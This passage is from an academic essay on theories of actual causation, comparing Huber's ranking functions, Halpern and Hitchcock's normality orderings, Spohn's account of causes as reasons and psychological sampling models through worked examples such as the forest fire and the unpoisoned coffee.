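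The constraints are versions of Lewis's 1979 priorities for judging how similar worlds are. Lewis put avoiding large violations of the laws of nature first, then matching the actual world exactly over as large a region as possible, then avoiding even small violations. Huber puts the match with actual outside factors ahead of all the laws. He also prefers any number of late violations to a single early one, whereas for Lewis the number can matter.

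### The forest fire in ranks

In the disjunctive forest fire, F = max(L, M). Huber simplifies the model by treating the lightning and the match as outside factors. Suppose that lightning and a dropped match each add 1 to a world's rank, and breaking the equation adds 3. Then every world that obeys the equation is more typical than every world that breaks it.

Huber turns these typicality ranks into distances from the actual world by adding a number for each outside factor that differs from its actual value. The number is one more than the highest typicality rank, so here it is 6. Subtracting 2 from every total then gives the actual world a distance of 0.

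| Lightning | Match | Fire | Obeys the equation? | Typicality rank | Distance from the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | 5 | 3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 4 | 8 |
| No | Yes | No | No | 4 | 8 |
| No | No | No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| No | No | Yes | No | 3 | 13 |

In the closest world without a match, at distance 5, lightning still strikes and the forest still burns, as the equation implies. The closest world with neither lightning nor a match is at distance 10, and it has no fire. The typicality ranks would give a wrong answer about the match, because the most typical world without a match also has no lightning, and so no fire.

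The distances also determine whether the forest would have burned if there had been no lightning or no match. The equations do not, because an intervention has to set particular variables, and "no lightning or no match" does not specify which. The two closest worlds that fit this description are both at distance 5, and the forest burns in both, so it would still have burned.

### What the theorems prove

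Huber proves that if the typicality ranks respect the equations, one can recover every equation from them. In the table, for each of the four combinations of lightning and match, F = max(L, M) holds in the lower-ranked of the two possible worlds. He also proves that if the ranks satisfy both constraints, they agree with the equations about every statement to which the equations assign a truth value. The method of adding a large number for each changed outside factor always produces such ranks. Huber concludes that "structural equations are insufficient and unnecessary for causality".

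This theory still uses normality. The forest fire and the coffee with the antidote can agree on every counterfactual but differ in typicality rank, and Huber uses those ranks to decide which witness worlds are acceptable. He also changes the test that made the antidote a cause under Halpern's sample ranks. Halpern compared the witness world with the actual world, but Huber compares it with the most typical world where the side variables have their actual values. In the coffee example, the side variable is the assassin's restraint, and the most typical world without poison has rank 0. The witness has rank 1, so it is less typical and fails the test, and the antidote is not a cause. The match is still a cause, because its witness has rank 0 and the most typical world with lightning has rank 1. The new test rules out the antidote even in the royal court where poison is more common than antidote,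 as long as poison is still atypical.

The theorems show that ranks can contain all the information in the equations, but some causal information must still come from outside the ranks. In the F = L example, the most normal worlds with lightning have a fire, and the most normal worlds with a fire have lightning, so the typicality ranks don't show which depends on the other. Huber avoids this question by looking for equations only for variables that the modeller has already classed as depending on others, which means that normality alone doesn't explain the direction of causation.

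### Menzies on making a difference

Menzies had already made counterfactuals depend on normality in *Difference-Making in Context* (2004), where a cause is something that makes a difference to the normal course of events. The outcome must occur in the most normal worlds where the event happens, and not in the most normal worlds where it does not. Like Huber, Menzies doubts that the actual world is always the closest world to itself, so the first condition can fail even when both the event and the outcome happened. This test separates the match from the oxygen. There is normally oxygen, so there is normally a fire when someone strikes a match and no fire when nobody does. But normally nobody is striking a match, so there is normally no fire whether or not there is oxygen. The test does less well with the bottle. If people do not normally throw rocks at it, the bottle normally breaks when Billy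 throws and stays whole when he does not, so Billy's throw counts as a cause even though Suzy's rock hit it first.

### Spohn's theory of causes as reasons

Spohn, who introduced ranking functions, has a theory of causation that does not go through counterfactuals at all. Spohn (2006), in *Causation: An Alternative*, begins with an idea he traces to Hume: a cause comes before its effect and raises the effect's status in the given circumstances. He measures status with ranks. One can define how firmly a person believes B as

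τ(B) = κ(not B) − κ(B),

which is positive for belief and negative for disbelief. A is then a direct cause of B if both happened, A came first, and

τ(B | A and history) > τ(B | not A and history),

where the history is everything that happened up to just before B, except A itself. In other words, A is a reason to believe B, given everything else that had happened. Indirect causes are linked to their effects by chains of direct ones.

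Unlike Halpern's rule, this definition uses the sizes of the gaps between ranks. In the forest-fire table, if lightning has struck, the firmness of belief in a fire is 5 − 2 = 3 with the match and 4 − 1 = 3 without it, so the match is not a cause. But a person might find it harder than the table implies to believe that lightning and a match together would fail to start a fire. If the world where they fail has rank 8 instead of 5, the firmness with the match rises to 8 − 2 = 6, and the match is a cause. The equation F = max(L, M) cannot express this difference, because it implies that lightning starts a fire with or without the match. The same approach could explain why the antidote is different, since an antidote gives no further reason to expect the victim to survive if there is no poison in the cup.

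Spohn's theory does not, however, explain why people choose the match over the oxygen as the cause of the fire. A conditional rank subtracts the rank of the condition, so how unusual it is for someone to strike a match or for oxygen to be missing makes no difference. The match and the oxygen are equally good reasons to expect a fire, each given the other. Spohn's ranks can therefore replace the structural equations, but they cannot explain the preference for the match, which Halpern and Hitchcock explain by normality.

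The theory also makes causation relative to someone's beliefs. Spohn (2000), in *Deterministic Causation*, says that Hume had the courage to take this step but sometimes felt it was absurd. Spohn tried in 1993 to make the ranks partly objective, but Huber (2011), in *Lewis Causation Is a Special Case of Spohn Causation*, calls the attempt "more complicated than successful". Huber recommends keeping Spohn's definition and using objective distances for the ranks. Any event that makes a difference by Lewis's counterfactual test is then also a direct cause by Spohn's definition, but Spohn's definition can also count an event as a cause when the effect would have happened anyway, as in the forest fire.

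Spohn has also extended his theory to counterfactuals. Rott (2016), in *»If Oswald had not killed Kennedy«*, objects that the extension fails when the counterfactual is about an indirect cause. One can define indirect causation as a chain of direct causes, but one cannot chain counterfactuals in the same way, because "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" can both be true when "if A, then C" is false.

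### The professor's pen

Halpern and Hitchcock call Huber's result "technically impressive" but prefer to keep the equations and normality separate. They argue that experiments can test the equations but not a normality ordering, which may depend on social rules and morals. This argument is too strong for statistical normality, because we can count how often something happens, such as a lightning strike. It works better for normality based on rules, because what a rule requires can differ from what a person would do.

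Their example is based on an experiment by Knobe and Ben Fraser. Professor Smith and an administrative assistant take the last two pens from the department office, and the lack of pens later causes a problem. Assistants may take pens but professors may not. Participants were much more willing to say that Smith caused the problem than that the assistant did.

Halpern and Hitchcock add a variable for whether the head of department introduces the policy against professors taking pens. Smith would take a pen with or without the policy. The problem occurs only if both people take a pen, so its equation is a minimum, like the one for the match and the oxygen. The table compares two ways of ranking the relevant worlds, and the policy is in force in all of them.

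| World | Ranks that follow what Smith would do | Ranks that follow the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both take a pen, and there is a problem (actual) | 0 | 1 |
| Only the assistant takes a pen (witness for Smith) | 1 | 0 |
| Only Smith takes a pen (witness for the assistant) | 0 | 1 |

No single ranking can both predict Smith's behaviour correctly and match the participants' causal judgement. The ranks in the middle column correctly imply that Smith would take a pen despite the policy, but they make his witness less normal than the actual world, so the assistant is a cause of the problem and Smith is not. The ranks in the last column make Smith the greater cause, as the participants judged, but they wrongly imply that he would have obeyed the policy.

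Huber replies that the policy is about what Smith ought to do, and that only typicality has to respect the equations. He accepts that, with the policy in force, Smith's taking a pen is more typical than his leaving it. This is consistent, but his ranks then do not explain why the participants chose Smith. To explain that, he would need a second ordering for rules and obligations, the kind of addition he wanted to avoid.

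A modeller could instead treat Smith's choice as an outside factor, with no equation of its own. The typicality ranks could then follow the policy while the distances kept Smith's actual choice fixed. But the conflict returns if the model explains the choice. Suppose Smith takes a pen whenever he has forgotten his own. When he has forgotten it, ranks that respect the equations make taking a pen more normal than not taking one, although the policy makes it less normal.

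A similar conflict can arise without any policy. In another of Hitchcock's examples, an assassin shoots a victim, and a backup would have shot if the assassin had not. It is unusual for either to shoot anyone. But if the ranking respects the equations, a world where only the backup shoots must be more typical than one where neither does. Huber accepts this because the backup would have shot. Halpern and Hitchcock can make an exception to the equations in such cases, as they did for the bodyguard who adds poison only after the antidote.

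### Building an ordering from a few statements

Halpern and Hitchcock also doubt that Huber's ranking function alone would be any simpler to use than their structural equations and normality ordering together. People must be able to hold a theory in their heads if they use it to judge causes, and a normality ordering seems far too large for that. With 50 yes-or-no variables, listing all the equations and the ordering separately would take roughly 50 × 2⁵⁰ bits, or more than 10¹⁶.

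Probability has the same difficulty, and Pearl's Bayesian networks are a standard solution. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow to each variable from the variables it directly depends on, called its parents. Each variable has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the entries that match a world, one from each table, gives the probability of that world. If none of the 50 variables has more than three parents, each table needs at most eight numbers, so 400 numbers are enough, compared with about a quadrillion without the network.

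Halpern and Hitchcock use the same method for normality, with degrees of typicality in place of probabilities. They save more space by using two of their guidelines for ordering worlds as default rules: variables typically obey their equations, and degrees of typicality for different variables are incomparable unless the modeller says otherwise. The whole ordering of the eight forest-fire worlds then follows from three statements:

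- F = max(L, M).
- It is more typical for there to be no lightning than lightning.
- It is more typical for there to be no dropped match than a dropped match.

For example, a world where lightning alone starts a fire is more normal than the actual world, because it has no dropped match and is otherwise just as typical. A world where a fire starts with neither lightning nor a match has more typical values for those two variables than the actual world, but it breaks the equation for fire, so the two worlds are incomparable. Huber's constraint would make the world with neither cause less normal than the actual world.

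The modeller can add comparisons between variables when there is a reason to. Because arson is illegal, for example, the modeller might treat a dropped match as more atypical than lightning, and the absence of a match as more typical than the absence of lightning. A fire from lightning alone is then more normal than a fire from a match alone.

This is also closer to how people argue about normality. A lawyer prosecuting the arsonist might argue that nobody could have foreseen the lightning, that a statute forbade lighting fires in the forest at that time of year, and that a dropped match could be expected to start a fire. Each claim is about one variable rather than a ranking of all eight worlds, and the jury can accept or reject it separately.

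The method does not favour using both structural equations and a normality ordering as clearly as Halpern and Hitchcock suggest. They note that Bayesian networks can also represent ranking functions, so Huber could build his typicality ranks from a similar list. But the shortest such list would still begin with F = max(L, M), so the equations remain the easiest way to write the ranks down, even if they are unnecessary in principle.

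## Normality as the probability of imagining an alternative

An ordering of worlds can make the match more of a cause than the oxygen, but it cannot measure how much more. Morris and colleagues applied Halpern and Hitchcock's theory to a game in which a player wins by drawing a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another. If the ordering follows probability, drawing a green ball can be a cause of winning when 49% of the balls in its box are green, but not when 51% are, because at 51% drawing a green ball is more normal than not drawing one. Halpern and Hitchcock did not intend their ordering to produce numerical ratings. Some psychologists have therefore replaced it with the probability that a person imagines each possibility, which lets causal strength change gradually.

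### Checking necessity and sufficiency

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, propose that people judge causes by imagining how things might have gone, and that they imagine normal possibilities more often than abnormal ones. The second idea has its roots in norm theory. In their model, a person considering whether an event caused an outcome repeats these steps:

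1. Imagine the event as present or absent, each with a probability that reflects how normal it is.
2. If the event is absent, check whether it was necessary. Keep everything else as it actually was and see whether the outcome disappears.
3. If the event is present, check whether it is sufficient. Let the other factors vary and see whether the outcome occurs.

The event's causal strength is the proportion of checks that it passes. Over many repetitions, this approaches

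P(absent) × necessity + P(present) × sufficiency.

The necessity check is the but-for test. It keeps the actual circumstances fixed because, as the philosopher James Woodward has argued, an event can be a good cause even if it was necessary only because of accidental features of the situation. The sufficiency check varies the circumstances because a good cause should still produce the outcome under slightly different conditions.

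Now suppose that an outcome depends on two independent factors, both of which occurred. Let f be the probability of imagining the event being judged, and let a be the probability of imagining the other factor. In a conjunctive structure, removing the event always removes the outcome, so its necessity is 1. Its sufficiency is a, because it produces the outcome only if the other factor is there too. The causal strength is

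(1 − f) × 1 + f × a = 1 − f(1 − a).

In a disjunctive structure, the other factor would have produced the outcome anyway, so the event's necessity is 0. The event is always enough by itself, so its sufficiency is 1. The causal strength is

(1 − f) × 0 + f × 1 = f.

Suppose that in the game with two boxes, one in ten balls in the first box is green and nine in ten in the second box are blue. The player draws a green ball and a blue ball, and wins. Assume for now that people imagine each draw as often as it would really happen. If the player needed both colours to win, the strength of the green draw is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, and that of the blue draw is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. If either colour was enough, the strength of the green draw is 0.1 and that of the blue draw is 0.9.

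Rarity has opposite effects in the two games because people more often imagine a rare event as absent, which gives more weight to the necessity check. An event always passes that check in the conjunctive game and always fails it in the disjunctive one. Psychologists call the higher rating for an abnormal event in a conjunctive structure abnormal inflation, and the lower rating in a disjunctive structure abnormal deflation.

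The conjunctive formula also gives the match and the oxygen different causal strengths. If people always imagine oxygen as present, the match has a strength of 1, and the oxygen's strength equals the probability of imagining someone striking a match, which is usually low.

This model allows normal events to count as causes, unlike the rules based on ranks and orderings. When an outcome depends on a single event, that event passes both checks every time, so its strength is 1 however normal it is. The sun is therefore a full cause of the rock's warmth, and the medicine is a full cause of Billy's recovery.

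### Correlation across imagined worlds

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, replace the two checks with a single calculation. They propose that people imagine many ways the situation could have gone, and rate an event as more of a cause the more it affects the outcome across those possibilities. In simple cases, this effect is the correlation between the event and the outcome, which is 1 if each occurs only when the other does and 0 if they are unrelated.

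Quillien and Lucas share Lombrozo's view of what causal selection is for, so they think people have to imagine both the scene without oxygen and the scene with oxygen but no lightning, where nothing burns.

Two things can be correlated without either causing the other, as when both have a common cause. The general version of the model, set out in the paper's supplementary information, avoids this problem by using interventions. One imagines a world and a copy of it, resets the event in the copy, and lets the consequences follow. The event's effect in that world is the change in the outcome divided by the change in the event. Causal strength is the average effect over many such pairs, multiplied by the standard deviation of the event and divided by that of the outcome. If nothing in the model influences both the event and the outcome, causal strength equals their correlation.

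In the conjunctive game, drawing a green ball makes a difference only in worlds where the player also draws a blue one, so its average effect is 0.9. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable with probability p is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 for the green draw. The player wins with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the standard deviation of winning is √(0.09 × 0.91), or about 0.286. The strength of the green draw is therefore

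0.9 × 0.3 / 0.286 ≈ 0.94.

The blue draw has the same standard deviation, but its average effect is 0.1 because it matters only when the player draws a green ball. Its strength is 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.286 ≈ 0.10.

In the disjunctive game, each draw makes a difference only when the other one fails. The average effect is now 0.1 for green and 0.9 for blue. The player wins with probability 0.91, which gives the same standard deviation as before, so the two strengths swap. The general formulas are:

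- conjunctive: √(a(1 − f) / (1 − fa))
- disjunctive: √(f(1 − a) / (f + a − fa))

An older measure of causal strength uses the average effect alone, which is how much more probable the outcome is with the event than without it. In these structures, the average effect depends only on the other factor, so it cannot explain why an event's rating changes when that event becomes rarer. Multiplying the average effect by the standard deviation of the event and dividing by the standard deviation of the outcome makes the measure depend on the event's own probability too.

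### Staying close to what happened

These correlations depend only on the ordinary probabilities, not on which balls the player actually drew. Suppose the player wins the disjunctive game by drawing a green ball but no blue one. The green draw alone won the game, but its correlation with winning is still 0.10, because players usually win by drawing a blue ball.

Quillien and Lucas solve this with a stability parameter, s, taken from Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp's earlier model of how people reason about counterfactuals. When imagining a world, people keep each factor as it actually was with probability s, and otherwise choose its value afresh according to its ordinary probability. The probability of imagining an event that did occur is therefore

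s + (1 − s) × its ordinary probability,

and the probability of imagining an event that did not occur is (1 − s) times its ordinary probability. If s = 0.5, someone who has seen the player draw a green ball imagines a green ball 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 55% of the time. At s = 0 the actual course of events has no influence, and at s = 1 people would imagine nothing else. The process applies to each factor separately, so an imagined world can keep the green ball and change the blue one, or turn out exactly like the actual world.

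A value of 0.73 best fitted the judgements in Quillien and Lucas's own experiments. With this value, the strength of the green draw in the game without a blue ball rises from 0.10 to 0.84. The next table gives the results when the player draws both colours.

| Structure | Draw being judged | Necessity and sufficiency | Correlation, s = 0 | Correlation, s = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | Green (f = 0.1, a = 0.9) | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
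| Conjunctive | Blue (f = 0.9, a = 0.1) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Disjunctive | Green (f = 0.1, a = 0.9) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Disjunctive | Blue (f = 0.9, a = 0.1) | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.49 |

Here f and a are the ordinary probabilities, before any adjustment for stability. In both models, the rare draw is the stronger cause in the conjunctive game and the common draw is the stronger cause in the disjunctive game. Adjusting for stability narrows the difference between the two draws, because people then imagine both as present most of the time.

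Neither model determines which events are causes. Icard and colleagues do not specify which circumstances to hold fixed when checking necessity in more complicated structures. Quillien and Lucas assume that people rule out events like Billy's throw, which had no influence on the bottle, before comparing the causes.

Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, extend both models to combinations of events, such as "the chocolate cake and the blueberry pie" causing a stomach ache. They treat the combination as one variable, which is 1 if both events occur and 0 otherwise. In the fire example, the match and the oxygen together correlate perfectly with burning, as Mill might have expected. But the match alone correlates nearly as well, because oxygen is almost always present, so people lose very little by leaving the oxygen out.

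### When the other factor becomes more common

The models disagree about how the probability of one factor affects the rating of another. Suppose the event being judged has a probability of 0.5 and the other factor's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With s = 0, the predictions are:

| Structure | Necessity and sufficiency | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | rises from 0.55 to 0.95 | rises from 0.23 to 0.90 |
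| Disjunctive | stays at 0.50 | falls from 0.90 to 0.23 |

Both models predict that in a conjunctive structure, where the outcome needs both factors, an event becomes a better cause as the other factor becomes more common. Conversely, it becomes a worse cause when the other factor is unusual, an effect called supersession. In a disjunctive structure, only the correlation falls as the other factor becomes more common, because the event then makes a difference in fewer worlds. Morris and colleagues found this kind of fall in people's ratings.

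Icard and colleagues' model predicts no change because its necessity check holds the other factor at its actual value. Since that factor did occur, the event always fails the check, however likely the other factor was. If the check let the other factor vary, the strength would be 1 − a(1 − f), which also falls as the other factor becomes more common. The disagreement is therefore about how the actual situation affects what people imagine, not whether they use probabilities.

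It also matters for the forest fire and the unpoisoned coffee, which have the same disjunctive equation. Suppose lightning, a dropped match and an antidote each have a probability of 0.1, and the assassin withholds the poison with probability 0.9. Icard and colleagues' formula depends only on the event's own probability, so it gives the match and the antidote the same strength, 0.1. With s = 0, the match's correlation with the fire is 0.69, while the antidote's correlation with survival is only 0.10. This is because lightning is rare, so the match makes a difference in most worlds, whereas the antidote seldom does because the coffee is seldom poisoned.

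This treats the antidote better, but the royal court is still a problem. If assassins there poison nine cups in ten, the antidote's correlation with survival rises to 0.69, even on a day when the cup held no poison. Stability lowers this to 0.44, which still seems too high because the antidote had nothing to neutralise.

### Breaking a rule as a kind of improbability

Neither model could explain why people blame Professor Smith for the shortage of pens if the probability of imagining an event depended only on how often it happens. Suppose professors and assistants each take a pen 90% of the time, although only assistants are allowed to. The shortage occurs only if both people take one, so Icard and colleagues' formula gives them the same causal strength, 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91.

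They suggest that people imagine things going as they should more often than frequency alone would predict. If people imagine Smith taking a pen only 40% of the time, because they readily think of him obeying the policy, Smith's causal strength is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96 and the assistant's is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. Most of the difference comes from the fall in the assistant's strength, even though nothing about the assistant has changed.

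This avoids the conflict that Smith's pen creates for ranks, because people can still expect Smith to take a pen 90% of the time. But it requires two probabilities for the same action, one for predicting it and one for imagining it.

Some independent evidence suggests that people combine frequency with what is good when they judge what is normal. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as how much television people watch. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal, and a third gave the normal amount. For television, the mean answers were 4.00 hours a day for the average, 2.34 for the ideal and 3.03 for the normal amount. The normal amount fell between the other two for 14 of the 20 quantities (70%), compared with the one third expected by chance.

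The exceptions suggest that people do not simply take a weighted average. For example, participants thought doctors were on average about 18 minutes late for an appointment and should ideally be 4 minutes late, but put the normal delay at slightly over 18 minutes. When Bear and Knobe repeated the study with a larger sample, three of the six exceptions again fell outside the range between the average and the ideal.

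Another of their experiments tested whether information about what is good changes people's idea of what is normal. Participants saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well a tool of that length worked. Some then adjusted a picture to show a normal tool, and others to show an average one. Both the average length and the best length influenced the "normal" tool. The "average" tool did not move towards the best length, so participants had not simply misremembered what they saw.

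What people call normal could still differ from what they tend to imagine, so a more direct test is to ask for the first example that comes to mind. *Children use positive prescriptive information when asked to predict random samples* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2024) reports earlier work finding that adults' answers fall between the average and the ideal. *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (2025) compares such answers with predictions of a randomly chosen item. The true average was 40, but adults' first answers averaged 73 when high values were best and 22 when low values were best (supplementary tables). Their predictions of a random item were much closer together, at 44 and 38.

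This supports using different probabilities for imagining and predicting, at least for adults. It does not show that people think of alternatives to a past event in the same way, or how much weight a particular rule should have. Icard and colleagues leave open how people combine frequency with rules. Without an independent measure of that combination, their model predicts whether breaking a rule raises or lowers a rating, but not by how much. Quillien and Lucas's stability formula has no term for rules, although they expect rules to affect what people imagine.

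### Whether people really sample

Both models describe people as sampling imagined worlds, but neither requires that people actually do this. Icard and colleagues say that sampling inspired their measure and that their experiments do not test whether people sample. One could replace the probabilities in their formula with any other measure of normality on the same scale. Quillien and Lucas point out that one can predict someone's answer to a probability question by assuming that the person draws samples, even if the person actually uses an equation.

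Quillien and Lucas calculated their model's predictions from 500,000 simulated rounds of each game, far more than anyone could imagine before answering a question. A small sample would often be useless for estimating a correlation. If someone imagined only five rounds of the game with s = 0, there would be a 59% chance that none included a green ball, and a correlation cannot be calculated for an event that never varies. Icard and colleagues' procedure is easier to carry out, since even one imagined world gives an answer, although a very rough one. People would also have to decide which factors to vary, since someone whose houseplants have died presumably does not imagine the Pope watering them.

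Mandel found that thinking about alternatives does not reliably raise causal ratings. This is less of a problem for these models than for the idea that people choose whichever event is easiest to undo as the cause. In a disjunctive structure, a rare event is easy to imagine away but has low causal strength, because the outcome would usually happen without it. Still, if people judge causes by imagining alternatives, one might expect telling them to do so to make some difference, unless they were already doing it unprompted.

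*Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) introduces the Exogenous Sampler, a model that specifies the mental steps by which people might reach their judgements. In a test with uncertain causal relations and both direct and more distant causes, it predicted counterfactual and causal judgements as well as the leading models did. Sampling is therefore a workable account of how people could make these judgements, but the result does not show that people make them this way, because the other models predicted them equally well.

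## Whether cases with the same structure require defaults

People judge the unpoisoned coffee and the forest fire differently, although the two cases have the same equations. Hall, Hitchcock and Halpern concluded that a theory of causation needs defaults as well as equations.

The philosophers Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer reject this conclusion in *Cause without Default* (2017). They suspect that when people judge two cases with the same equations differently, one of the models describes its case badly. They would fix the model and leave the definition of causation unchanged. They also argue that defaults are unclear, and that the influence of norms on causal judgements is a bias.

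### A variable for the neutralised poison

An antidote saves people by neutralising poison, but this coffee contained no poison to neutralise. The usual model has no variable for whether neutralisation takes place. Halpern and Hitchcock add one in a footnote to their paper on graded causation. Let A be 1 if the assassin adds poison, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, PN be 1 if a reaction neutralises the poison, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. Then

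PN = A × B and VS = max(1 − A, PN).

In the actual context, A = 0 and B = 1, so PN = 0 × 1 = 0 and VS = max(1, 0) = 1.

Under the 2005 definition, the antidote is a cause of survival if it satisfies AC1, AC2 and AC3. AC1 holds because the bodyguard added the antidote and the victim survived, and AC3 holds because the candidate is a single event. AC2 requires a situation where the victim dies without the antidote. This can happen only if there is poison, so we have to set A to 1.

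| Situation | A | B | PN | VS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poison, no antidote (necessity) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poison and antidote (sufficiency) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poison and antidote, with PN held at its actual value (sufficiency) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the antidote fails the sufficiency condition, which requires the victim to survive even when we hold variables on the path from the antidote to survival at their actual values. Neutralisation (PN) is one of these variables, and if it stays at 0 when there is poison in the cup, the victim dies with or without the antidote.

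Treating PN as a side variable does not help. For the victim to die without the antidote, we would have to set PN to 0, but then the poison would also kill when the antidote is present. No choice satisfies both conditions, so the antidote is not a cause. Billy's throw fails the conditions in the same way, because his rock never hits the bottle.

Halpern and Hitchcock call this treatment "arguably preferable" to their own solution with normality. It handles the royal court better, because an antidote that neutralised nothing does not count as a cause, however often assassins strike there. If the assassin does add poison, removing the antidote changes VS from 1 to 0, so the antidote correctly counts as a cause.

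The new model also counts the assassin's restraint as a cause of survival, whereas the normality ordering excluded both the restraint and the antidote. If we set B to 0, the victim dies with poison and lives without it. It seems natural to say that the victim lived because nobody poisoned the coffee. This verdict also fits the argument in *Normal Causes for Normal Effects* that theories based on abnormality systematically mispredict people's judgements when the effect is normal.

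The forest fire and the coffee differ in what physically happened, so normality is not needed to tell them apart. A critic might object that a similar variable would remove the match as a cause of the fire. Let N be 1 if someone drops a match and no lightning strikes, so that N = M × (1 − L) and F = max(L, N). These equations have the same form as the new ones for the coffee, and the match is no longer a cause. But this N does not describe any step by which the match starts a fire. A dropped match sets light to the undergrowth whether or not lightning strikes nearby. If N instead represented that flame, its equation would be N = M, its actual value would be 1, and the match would still be a cause.

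### Objections to defaults

Fischer (2021), in *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, quotes Blanchard and Schaffer's complaint that defaults "come close to a free parameter", which lets theorists build in whatever result they want. McDonald (2025), in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, adds that a complete theory would have to specify which norms count and how to weigh them when they conflict. Halpern and Hitchcock concede part of this in their earlier paper on modelling, where they say that adding defaults makes a model harder to justify, because the modeller has to defend the defaults as well as the variables and equations.

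Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, argues that a normality ordering predicts conflicting intuitions in cases where people's judgements are firm. The antidote case seems to be an example. If the verdict depended on how abnormal poisoning is, people with different beliefs about crime should disagree about whether the antidote saved anyone, but presumably they do not.

Ranks can also make a verdict depend on unrelated events. Suppose the antidote has rank 1, poison has rank 2, and the ranks of independent events add up. The actual world, with the antidote and no poison, has rank 1. The witness world, with poison and no antidote, has rank 2, so Halpern's rule excludes it. Now suppose someone across town has dropped a lit match, which also has rank 1. This raises the actual world to rank 2. The witness world stays at rank 2, because the definition lets us treat the match as a side variable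 and set it to 0. The rule allows ties, so the antidote now counts as a cause of survival. Halpern and Hitchcock's partial ordering avoids this absurd result, because the witness world still contains poison and so is still incomparable with the actual world.

Blanchard and Schaffer's remaining objection is psychological. As Fischer explains it, they think people's concept of causation doesn't include norms, but biases about norm-breaking interfere when people apply it. One point in their favour is that moral judgements influence much more than causal judgements. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* (2015), by Jonathan Phillips, Jamie Luguri and Joshua Knobe, describes similar effects on judgements about freedom, intentional action, and the difference between doing and allowing. If one general process produces all these effects, there is less reason to build norms into the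 concept of a cause in particular. However, Phillips and his colleagues suggest that moral judgements change which alternatives people regard as relevant. This process is close to what the normality theories propose, and it need not be a mistake.

McDonald's *Norms in Actual Causation* examines two main ways of arguing from norm-sensitive judgements to a normative theory of causation, and concludes that a non-normative theory is better supported in both cases. Schaffer has proposed that causal claims involve implicit contrasts for both cause and effect, and that these contrasts explain everything that others use defaults to explain. Lipton explained the disagreement about the famine in a similar way.

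### Where the extra variable does not help

In the staged poisoning, the second bodyguard adds poison only after the first has added an antidote. In the same notation as before, A = B, and all four variables have the actual value 1. This time the antidote neutralises some poison.

To test whether the antidote is a cause, we hold A at its actual value of 1 and set B to 0. Then PN = 0 and VS = 0, so necessity holds. If we set B back to 1, every variable has its actual value and the victim survives, so sufficiency holds. The 2005 definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of survival, although most people deny this.

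Adding more variables cannot change this. Any accurate model that includes the poison implies that the victim would have died if the poison had been present without the antidote. The 2005 definition always allows a side variable to keep its actual value, so the antidote will always count as a cause. Survival would no longer depend on the antidote if the model left out the poison, but a model of a poisoning plot should presumably include it.

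An opponent of defaults could change the definition of causation or accept that the antidote caused the survival. The second response is not absurd, since the antidote did neutralise a deadly poison and people may deny it credit because the bodyguards were frauds. But it explains away the common verdict that the antidote was not a cause, and so does not provide a better model that reproduces that verdict.

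Omissions raise a different difficulty. Blanchard and Schaffer discuss flowers that die because nobody watered them, although either the gardener or the Queen of England could have. Let G be 1 if the gardener waters the flowers, Q be 1 if the Queen does, and D be 1 if the flowers die. Then D = (1 − G) × (1 − Q), and both omissions pass the but-for test. Adding a variable cannot remove the Queen's omission from the list of causes, because the flowers would still have lived if she had watered them.

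Blanchard and Schaffer instead remove the variable Q. They rely on the rule that variables should not have values we are unwilling to take seriously, and nobody takes seriously the possibility of the Queen doing the watering. The gardener's omission is then the only omission in the model.

Fischer replies that this reintroduces normality. By the same rule, someone who oddly believes that watering these flowers is the Queen's job and not the gardener's should leave out the gardener and conclude that only the Queen's omission was a cause. A belief about who ought to water the flowers would then determine which variables the model includes. Fischer concludes that if such beliefs are unclear or biased, it is better to confine them to the defaults than to let them affect the choice of variables.

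This is a strong reply. Removing variables can also be impractical, as it was for the hundred doctors.

Normality does not fully solve the problem of omissions either. In *Absence and Abnormality*, Vaassen (2022) argues that double prevention provides counterexamples to two influential ways of using abnormality to decide which absences are causes. In double prevention, one event stops something that would have prevented the outcome. In some guns, for example, pulling the trigger removes a catch that was holding back a spring. The absence of the catch helps to explain why the gun fires, yet it is normal for a gun to work that way.

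### What makes a model apt

The choice of model can replace defaults only if we can recognise a good model without first looking at its causal verdicts. McDonald lists three rules that philosophers generally accept. A variable's values must exclude one another, they must cover all the ways the event could have gone, and different variables must represent distinct events. The model must also be accurate, meaning that it assigns each variable its actual value and implies only true counterfactuals.

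These rules do not exclude the original model of the coffee, which is incomplete but contains nothing false. Blanchard and Schaffer therefore add that a model needs "enough events to capture the essential structure" of the situation. McDonald objects that they do not explain which structure is essential. Without an explanation, a modeller could call a variable essential whenever including it gave the desired verdict, which is the kind of freedom that Blanchard and Schaffer dislike in defaults.

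McDonald proposes a more definite rule, Evident Mediation, which requires a model to include partial mediators. A partial mediator, in the usual sense, is a variable that carries some but not all of one variable's influence on another. PN is an example because VS depends on A both directly and through PN. When two rocks hit a window at the same moment, by contrast, each rock's impact carries the whole influence of its throw, so a model can leave the impacts out.

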